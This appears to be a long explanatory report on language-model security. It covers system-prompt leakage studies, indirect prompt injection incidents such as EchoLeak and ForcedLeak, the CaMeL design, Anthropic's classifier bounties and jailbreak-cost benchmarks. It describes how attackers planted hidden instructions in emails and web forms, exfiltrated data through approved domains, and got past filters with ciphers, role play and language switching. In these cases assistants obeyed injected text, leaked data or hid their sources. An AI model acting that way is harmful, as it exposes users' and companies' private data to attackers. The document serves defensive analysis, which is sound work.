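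Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, avoided this difficulty by writing the system prompt themselves. They put a random 16-character code in it, told each model never to reveal the code, and had an AI agent with a human supervisor try to extract it. They obtained the exact code from 296 of 363 models. Of the other 67, 50 were still in the queue and the researchers had discarded 17, so not all 67 had resisted.

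More than half of the successful attempts involved switching to a language other than English. That fits Wei and colleagues' explanation that a model's abilities extend further than its training to refuse. But the study counted a model as leaking after a single success, so it doesn't measure how often an attack would work. A model might also be less likely to reveal something that looks like a password than a meaningless code.

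### Why "keep this secret" fails, and a proposed defence

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside three small open-weight models. As a model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a certain amount of attention, which determines how much that token influences the result. The researchers compared the average attention on the instruction to keep the prompt secret (A_def) with the average attention on the attacker's message (A_adv):

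defence attention ratio = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

The ratio was usually lower when an attack succeeded, often from the first token of the answer. This is called attention drift. The attacker's words match what the model is about to write slightly better than the defensive instruction does. The model converts these match scores into attention with an exponential function, which turns small differences into large ones. Low attention to the instruction may cause the leak, but it could also be a sign that the model has already started to comply.

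The proposed defence, called AREA, adds a soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers used in place of ordinary tokens, just after the defensive instruction. Training adjusts only these numbers, not the model's weights. It aims to pull attention back to the defensive instruction, produce a fixed refusal when someone attacks, and leave answers to normal questions unchanged.

The researchers compared AREA with other defences on 50 realistic system prompts. Another language model scored from 1 to 10 how much information leaked and how useful the answers to ordinary questions were. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

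| Defence | Information leaked | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper, which checks answers for leaks | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt with learned numbers | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec, which also replaces the written prompt | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

AREA leaks slightly more than the two strongest alternatives but does far less damage to the product. Training it takes about nine minutes per system prompt and requires access to the model's weights, so the platform would have to do it rather than a small developer renting the model.

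It also doesn't fully protect against a persistent attacker. In a worst-case test, the researchers repeatedly picked whichever attack came closest to the real prompt, which an actual attacker couldn't know. After 90 rounds, the answers were much closer in meaning to the prompt, though they were mostly paraphrases.

### Does a leaked prompt matter?

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps and does not count their extraction as a cybersecurity risk. A guardrail that works only while attackers don't know the prompt's wording is weak, and the leaking rates suggest that attackers can learn the wording anyway. Serpa and colleagues point out that collections of leaked prompts from more than 30 AI products are already on GitHub.

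The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, partly agrees. Serpa and colleagues quote its advice that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". Yet OWASP includes system prompt leakage in its top ten risks for language model applications, because developers put secret information in prompts.

Others think the wording itself is useful to attackers. From the internal defence rules that Yang and colleagues found in a few prompts, an attacker can learn what the model will refuse and why, and can then more easily write something the rules don't cover. Yang and colleagues also cite a reported flaw in the coding agent Windsurf, in which an attacker could use details from the leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain configuration files. The prompt helped the attacker find the tool, but the serious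 mistake was protecting it poorly. A leaked prompt can also save an attacker work, as when Trim adapted one for his hacking tool.

The commercial objection to leaked system prompts is that a competitor can copy the product. This matters little to Anthropic, whose main product is the model, but for a small developer on the GPT Store, the prompt may be most of the product. *Just Ask* argues that the harm goes well beyond the loss of intellectual property.

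But keeping the wording secret only partly protects such a developer. *PRSA*, a study of services that sell prompts or applications built on them, tried to reproduce a prompt's function from a few examples of its input and output, without extracting the text. It succeeded for 46.1% of the prompts on marketplaces and 52% of the applications in app stores. A competitor can therefore often imitate a product just by using it. The exact prompt would still help when imitation fails, and would probably make a better copy.

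Nobody in this dispute has good evidence on how much a leaked prompt helps an attacker. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how closely the leaked text resembles the original, not what an attacker could do with it. A useful experiment would give two groups of attackers the same application, show the prompt to only one group, and compare their results. Until someone does this, it is sensible to judge a leak by what the prompt contained. A leaked API key is a serious incident whatever the model's developer thinks of prompt secrecy, but there is no harm in leaking an instruction to be friendly and brief.

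### What to keep out of a system prompt

OWASP says a system prompt must not contain API keys, database passwords or connection strings, which tell software how to reach a database. These belong in the software around the model. The travel planner's model, for example, could have sent that software a route request, and the software could have added the key and called the mapping service. The key would never have entered the model's input, so no prompt attack could have made the model reveal it.

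The leaks Yang and colleagues found add personal details and private documents to the list. An application that needs a confidential document to answer a question should fetch it only for users allowed to read it. Putting the document in the system prompt makes it available to everyone who talks to the model.

StackHawk's *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM07*, a security company's guide, also warns against putting descriptions of internal systems and access rules in the prompt. A prompt can tell an assistant that only managers may see salaries, but ordinary code has to check whether the user is a manager. Serpa and colleagues also advise developers to enforce critical rules outside the model. A shop's refund limit can stay in the prompt so that the assistant quotes it correctly, as long as the payment software rejects larger refunds.

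## Company and customer data taken through connected assistants: EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

An assistant connected to a company's mailbox and files can leak more than its training data and system prompt. It can retrieve new data for every question, so an attacker who gains control of it may reach whatever the employee using it can read. The attacker doesn't need an account with the company, because the instructions can arrive in an email or through a website form. This is called indirect prompt injection.

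The two best-documented flaws of this kind are EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce. Security companies found both in 2025 and reported them privately, and there is no sign that criminals used either. An attack on Instagram accounts in 2026 did have victims.

### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the emails, documents and chats that the employee can open, and puts the best matches into the model's input next to the question. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how researchers at the security company Aim exploited this. Four conditions had to hold:

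1. Text from outside the company could get in, here as an email from a stranger.
2. Copilot retrieved the email and placed it beside private data.
3. The model treated part of the email as an instruction.
4. An outgoing channel carried the data to the attacker.

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI security, discussed Ravia's account in a post with the same title. He calls the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and says he had already seen such attacks on a dozen products.

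The EchoLeak email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved it, followed the instructions and put the most sensitive details from its input into a web address in its answer. The employee's software opened that address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. Copilot also left the email out of its list of sources, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

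Aim calls this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The employee does have to use Copilot, though, as the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) makes clear. To make the attack more likely to work, the researchers wrote an email that Copilot would retrieve for questions on many common office topics.

Microsoft had put several guardrails in place against attacks like this. A classifier was supposed to catch injected instructions, but the email got through because it read like a request to a human colleague. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed some. The last guardrail let the browser load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward the request to an outside server.

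### Dates, severity and victims

Aim's researchers spent about three months studying how Copilot worked and found the flaw in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June.

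Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very slow for such a fix. He said this was partly because the problem was new and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. During those months, Microsoft had documentation of EchoLeak, but other companies with similar assistants did not. Gruss worried that the same weakness might affect their products, such as Agentforce.

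EchoLeak has an entry, CVE-2025-32711, in the public catalogue of software flaws, where jailbreaks seldom appear. Entries usually carry a severity score from 0 to 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). In both assessments, the attacker needed no account and the victim didn't have to do anything. The scores rate how much damage the flaw could do, so they aren't evidence that anyone has used it.

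The attack could expose anything in the model's input, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from emails, stored documents and Teams conversations. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, administrators could not have prevented it by changing a setting. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which suggests that some other configuration was safer and is somewhat inconsistent with Ravia's statement. Both statements come from Aim, which sells protection against these attacks.

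No victim is known. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" in the flaw's catalogue entry, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. Microsoft's assurance presumably rests on its own logs, which outsiders can't check.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, meaning that it worked on a real product, which doesn't imply that anyone stole data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in the same product, found in February 2024, in which an email made Copilot gather private data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak required no click. Microsoft took about five months to fix the 2024 flaw too.

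### ForcedLeak: the same chain through a web form

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which businesses keep their customers' contact details and sales history. Its Agentforce product lets companies build AI agents that work with these records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company Noma had found a way to extract the records through an agent. The flaw affected organisations that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns submissions from a public website form into sales enquiries in the CRM.

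An attacker could fill in the form like any other visitor and include instructions for the agent. The database stored this text alongside genuine enquiries, and the agent later read it.

Salesforce, like Microsoft, let its software contact only approved addresses. But one approved domain had expired and anyone could buy it, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Salesforce's security rules would still have let its software contact the domain after someone else bought it.

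| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | An email from a stranger | A public web form |
| Data at stake | Emails, files and chats within Copilot's reach | Customer records in the CRM |
| Outgoing channel | An approved Microsoft service that passed requests on | An expired domain still on the approved list |
| Reported | January 2025 | 28 July 2025 |
| Fix | Repairs on Microsoft's servers, complete in May 2025 | Salesforce recovered the domain and enforced a list of trusted addresses by late September 2025 |
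| Severity score | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the US database | 9.4, raised from 9.1 |
| Known abuse | None | None |

Microsoft scored EchoLeak under version 3.1 of the scoring system, while Rankiteo, a site that aggregates security news, gives ForcedLeak's score under version 4.0. ForcedLeak's slightly higher score therefore doesn't show that it was worse.

The evidence that nobody abused ForcedLeak is also weaker. It comes from Rankiteo's summary of a report in The Register that Salesforce had seen no sign of abuse. The expired domain was still for sale when Noma looked, which supports this. An attacker would have had to own the domain to use that channel, so probably nobody was using it then. Noma's discovery doesn't rule out abuse through another channel.

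Salesforce's fix restricted where the agent could send data but didn't change how it reads a form. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes an earlier demonstration in which Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity also got instructions into a Salesforce assistant by registering on the victim's website. His instructions made the assistant replace customers' email addresses with ones he controlled, so future messages would go to him. The attack didn't need the assistant to open a link, so a list of trusted web addresses might not have stopped it.

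Salesforce fixed Bargury's version on 11 July 2025. Noma reported ForcedLeak 17 days later, through much the same entry point.

### Instagram, ChatGPT and Grok

The Instagram attack used no hidden text. In March 2026 Meta began rolling out an AI support assistant that could help people recover their accounts. Attackers asked it to link somebody else's account to an email address they controlled, then used that address to reset the password. The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta's own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) lists Barack Obama's White House account, the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force among the victims. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

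The attack became public when hackers posted videos of it on Telegram and other platforms. The Indian Express calls it prompt injection, but the attackers seem to have needed little more than a polite request. The main fault was that Meta let the assistant change recovery details without proof of ownership. A human support worker under the same rules could have made the same mistake.

In this case, unlike in EchoLeak, the attackers talked to the assistant themselves. The victims were still people outside the conversation, because the assistant had control over their accounts.

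ShadowLeak, which researchers at the security company Radware reported in June 2025, is a better comparison with EchoLeak. It allowed an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send the contents to an attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August by stopping ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it had been given.

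Zvika Babo, one of those researchers, soon found a way to send data out through addresses that ChatGPT left unaltered, because OpenAI had blocked only one way of using the outgoing channel. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, he reported this second attack, ZombieAgent, in September, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. ZombieAgent could reach Outlook, Google Drive and the code-hosting site GitHub as well as Gmail. Both attacks were demonstrations, with no known victims.

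A researcher at the security company Adversa showed that a hostile web page could make xAI's Grok send out a user's chats and other personal information when the user asked it to summarize the page. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, drawing on Ars Technica, reports that xAI had known about the flaw since June 2026 and that the attack still worked in August. Users could do little to protect themselves except keep Grok away from unfamiliar pages.

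### Do 90% of successful attacks leak data?

Articles on AI security often state that 90% of successful attacks on language models leak sensitive data. The figure comes from Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI applications. Sarig (2024) announced it in *The State of Attacks on GenAI* on 9 October 2024 as a finding from more than 2,000 applications. Pillar collected the data over three months, according to Security Boulevard's *Attacks on GenAI Models Can Take Seconds, Often Succeed* (2024).

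The 90% figure is the share of successful attacks that leaked data. Pillar also found that 20% of jailbreak attempts got past the guardrails. If both figures cover the same attempts, about 18% of all attempts leaked data (0.2 × 0.9). They may not, because Pillar also studied prompt injections. Sarig's announcement doesn't give the number of successful attacks.

The definition of sensitive data matters even more. A research library's summary of Pillar Security's report describes prompt leaking as the main way successful attacks exposed sensitive information. The examples SC Media describes from the report also involve bypassed guardrails and exposed system prompts. A chatbot that reveals an instruction to be friendly could therefore be counted as leaking sensitive data, just like one that reveals a customer's records. There is also a risk of circularity, because an attack meant to extract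 information succeeds when the information leaks.

The sample was also quite different from Copilot, since customer support chatbots made up 57.6% of the applications. Pillar's data came from applications it could monitor rather than a random selection, and some of the attackers were merely curious.

The claim has become less precise with repetition. IBM's *AI jailbreak*, an introductory guide, attributes the numbers to "a recent study" and cites them as evidence that jailbreak success rates are rising, which a single three-month study can't establish. IBM also says some attacks take less than four seconds, but SC Media reports that four seconds was the fastest Pillar recorded.

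The figure is decent evidence that many chatbots in 2024 revealed information their operators wanted to keep private, but it can't be used to estimate how often companies lose customer data through connected assistants.

### Where to break the chain

EchoLeak needed all four conditions, so Microsoft could have stopped it by reliably removing any one of them. But each condition also helps make the assistant useful.

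One approach is to limit what untrusted text can make an assistant do. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside emails from internal documents in the model's input and labeling the emails with an instruction never to follow commands inside them. Labels help, but they still depend on the model following them, and Ye and colleagues found that models often judge where text comes from by its style. It is safer to enforce the limit in ordinary software, for example by switching off an assistant's other tools once it has read a stranger's email. Microsoft has reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Ignoring these messages entirely prevents strangers from using them to steal data through the assistant, but employees can then no longer ask it about emails from customers.

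Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for the task. Ravia describes EchoLeak as a "scope violation" because an outside email led the model to use data that the sender had no right to see. An agent that handles new web enquiries needs to read the enquiry and perhaps a product list, but not every customer's file. The principle is harder to apply to Copilot, which companies buy because it searches everything an employee can open.

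Willison considers blocking the outgoing channel generally the easiest option. Amazon did this after a similar flaw in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. Partial blocks have a worse record. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both got through lists of approved addresses, and ZombieAgent got around OpenAI's rule against altering addresses. A company that uses such a list has to check what each approved service can do and whether any approved domain has lapsed.

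Bargury similarly distinguishes between soft and hard boundaries. Soft boundaries, such as training, filters and written instructions, make an attack less likely to work, while hard boundaries make an action technically impossible. He calls a soft boundary "an imaginary boundary", which is an overstatement, since filters do stop careless attackers and force skilled ones to make more attempts. But Willison points out that even a 1% failure rate is too high in security, because an attacker will look for that 1%. Zenity found that companies often loosen hard boundaries under competitive pressure, because the boundaries remove features that customers like.

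IBM's guide recommends human approval for sensitive actions. This works well when the person can see what they are approving, such as an email with its recipient and full text. It would not have helped against EchoLeak, because images load without an approval step.

Clicking a link isn't informed approval either. In the 2024 Copilot flaw, the link contained data that the user couldn't see. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a later demonstration in which one click on a genuine Microsoft link let an attacker keep questioning Copilot after the user had closed the chat. The flaw affected the consumer version of Copilot, not Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft has fixed it.

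The approval also has to come from the right person. In the Instagram attack, the attacker was the one typing and would have approved any request. A confirmation request sent to the account's existing email address would have reached the owner instead.

### Can anyone remove prompt injection completely?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can be fully prevented, because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that stopped SQL injection. Training a model to prefer trusted instructions, or marking the untrusted parts of its input, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He therefore expects these measures to reduce successful attacks but not eliminate them.

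David C compares the problem to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can normally fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he considers language models inherently confusable. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after its designers have limited the possible damage, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

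Gruss is a little more hopeful. He agrees that the basic flaw is mixing trusted and untrusted text in one "thought process", but he thinks a new design could separate them, either inside the model or in the application around it. He and David C disagree partly about what counts as a solution. David C's argument is about whether a model can be fooled, but a company may be satisfied if a fooled model can't do anything harmful.

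*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that aims for that second goal. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's email and send it to a colleague. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the email and extracts the date but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a security policy before every action.

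A hostile email could still make the second model return the wrong date, but it could not add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. The policy could also stop the software from sending information from a private file to an outside address. This would have blocked EchoLeak if the software also checked image loading against the policy.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as handling email and bank payments. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That seven-point drop is worth accepting for an assistant that reads strangers' emails alongside confidential files.

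The benchmark doesn't measure all of CaMeL's drawbacks, though. Someone has to write and update the security policies. If they are too strict, the software asks for permission so often that users start approving requests without reading them. CaMeL is also better suited to tasks whose steps are clear from the request. If a user tells an assistant to deal with whatever has arrived in the inbox, the emails determine what it does next, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

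## Paying people to break guardrails: public challenges and bounties

A design like CaMeL limits what an assistant can do once an attack has compromised it. That doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for a chemical weapon, so developers also build guardrails to try to stop such answers from reaching the user. Some pay outsiders to attack these guardrails, which also gives people who find jailbreaks a legal way to earn money from them.

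Anthropic has published the most detail about this kind of testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters against universal jailbreaks and the bounty that tested them. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong.

### From written rules to a filter

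The method starts with a constitution, a list of the kinds of content that the model may and may not produce, written in plain English. In the part on chemical weapons, for example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are important because without them the classifiers would block too many harmless questions. Anthropic turns the rules into classifiers in five steps:

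1. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors.
5. It fine-tunes two language models on all of this, one to check requests and the other to check answers.

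When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate fresh examples without waiting for real attacks.

The input classifier checks the request before the model answers. It also blocks attempts to set up a secret code for the reply, since the output classifier might not recognize harmful content written in one. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. This lets users still watch an answer appear word by word.

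### The private bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of them actively took part. They had two months to find a single jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

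A language model graded the answers against a checklist of key facts that Anthropic had compiled from the answers of a model without guardrails. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five. They estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid $95,000, including nearly $3,000 for answering surveys about working hours.

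One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier detected harmful content. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count this against the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

Participants also learned to exploit the grading. Some reworded a question so vaguely that it became nearly harmless, and others got the model to write such long answers that some of the checklist's facts were bound to appear. Many partial successes were therefore less dangerous than their scores suggest.

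The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. No company could sell a chatbot that refused so often, so the bounty showed only that a very strict filter can resist universal jailbreaks.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that a complex process has many steps. The best participant's reports together contained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker needed all ten answers and had a 60% chance of getting each, the chance of success would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

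This calculation, a simpler version of theirs, assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker knows nothing to begin with. A trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs only one answer. Willison's criticism is therefore strongest for skilled attackers, while the universal standard makes more sense for novices. (Anthropic did pay for partial jailbreaks, which is how it spent most of the $95,000.)

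### A version people could use

Anthropic then trained a pair of classifiers that needed less computing power, using rules about chemical weapons alone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, describes a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training, 86% of the attempts succeeded, and adding the classifiers cut this to 4.4%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

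The 86% is higher than a typical success rate because the test included many of the most effective attacks known. Sharma and colleagues also tested a random sample of the bounty participants' prompts. Of these, 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the prototype's input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Nearly all of the protection therefore came from the classifiers rather than refusal training.

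The 0.38-point rise is equally uncertain. It represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant. It also covers only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to all the CBRN rules, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

### Why rare attacks make screening expensive

Even a low false-alarm rate blocks many harmless requests when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them attacks, and its classifier detects 95% of attacks but also blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. The numbers are invented, though the two percentages are close to Anthropic's.

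attacks blocked = 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless requests blocked = 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

Only about one blocked request in 530 is an attack. Perfect detection would catch five more attacks but still block 50,000 people with harmless questions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would spare 45,000 of them. Staff can't easily check the blocked requests by hand, because at two minutes each this would take nearly 1,700 hours.

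Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so students and chemists would have more of their questions blocked than other people.

A 5% miss rate is also worse when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because some ideas never work and a good one can work repeatedly. But repeated attempts also leave a record, and an account with 19 blocked requests about nerve agents deserves more attention than an account with one.

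### One week open to everyone

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. There were eight questions this time. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak. It called a second jailbreak borderline because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some questions. The successful methods included role play, ciphers and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals.

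Two days into the challenge, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different participants won the two prizes. Anthropic also rewarded the other two who finished, bringing the total to $55,000.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have updated them and investigated suspicious accounts.

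Both points are fair, but criminals have more time than the week the challenge allowed, and they don't have to tell Anthropic when they succeed. The challenge was also more realistic than the private bounty in one important way, because its organisers designed it to stress-test a system they hoped to put into their products.

### The cheaper successor

In later testing, attackers found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's original design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces these jailbreaks to two kinds of attack. In one, attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless text and had the model reassemble it. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which saw the answer without the question, couldn't tell what it meant.

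Such disguises make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the guardrails and receive a wrong answer. Cunningham and colleagues are still concerned, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that reduces accuracy less.

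To fix this, they used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, they had a small classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without much harm because it sends suspicious exchanges for a second check instead of blocking them.

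In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. As Claude processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a harm score. This costs almost nothing because Claude has already computed the activations. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

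final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two make different mistakes.

The probe was hard to train because each label covers a whole conversation, and a harmful answer can start with a harmless paragraph. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe itself scored as most harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

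Human attackers tested all four versions. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The screening cost is relative to the original design.

| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Screening cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
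| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In a December 2025 trial on live traffic, the probe sent only about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the hypothetical service with 10 million requests would block about 5,000 harmless ones instead of 50,000.

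The evidence that the final version is also the most robust is weaker. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious jailbreak. At the original design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. The four versions also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards during testing.

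A bounty can also miss jailbreaks. No participant found a universal jailbreak of the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How many unknown jailbreaks remain

Nobody can count the jailbreaks that people keep secret, but testers can measure how long a skilled person takes to find a new one, or try a large sample of possible attacks and see what share work.

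The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has jailbroken every system it tested, and it measures how long this takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies described. An expert could jailbreak the first model by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than almost anything else.

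Other subjects are often much less protected. Davies puts the time at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and says open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models aren't necessarily safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the resources a company puts into its defences matter far more.

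The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of its next model, GPT-5.6. AISI still reportedly found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's safety report, is the source for these claims and also reports that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI had found. The account is second-hand, but it agrees with AISI's record on earlier models.

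FAR.AI instead tested a large sample of attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public jailbreaks, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models, then 500 that experts had put together. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

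| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The counts depend on how many attacks the researchers tried, so the shares are more informative. Expert help raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini, even though the experts had not tailored their attacks to either model. For Grok's weakest area, cybersecurity, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $24. Such costs measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and aren't market prices.

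There may well be no universal jailbreaks for Claude and GPT among the 100 million combinations, but finding none in the test doesn't establish that. When 1,000 random trials produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence). If the random attacks were a fair sample, up to 300,000 of the combinations could be universal jailbreaks, many of them near-copies of each other.

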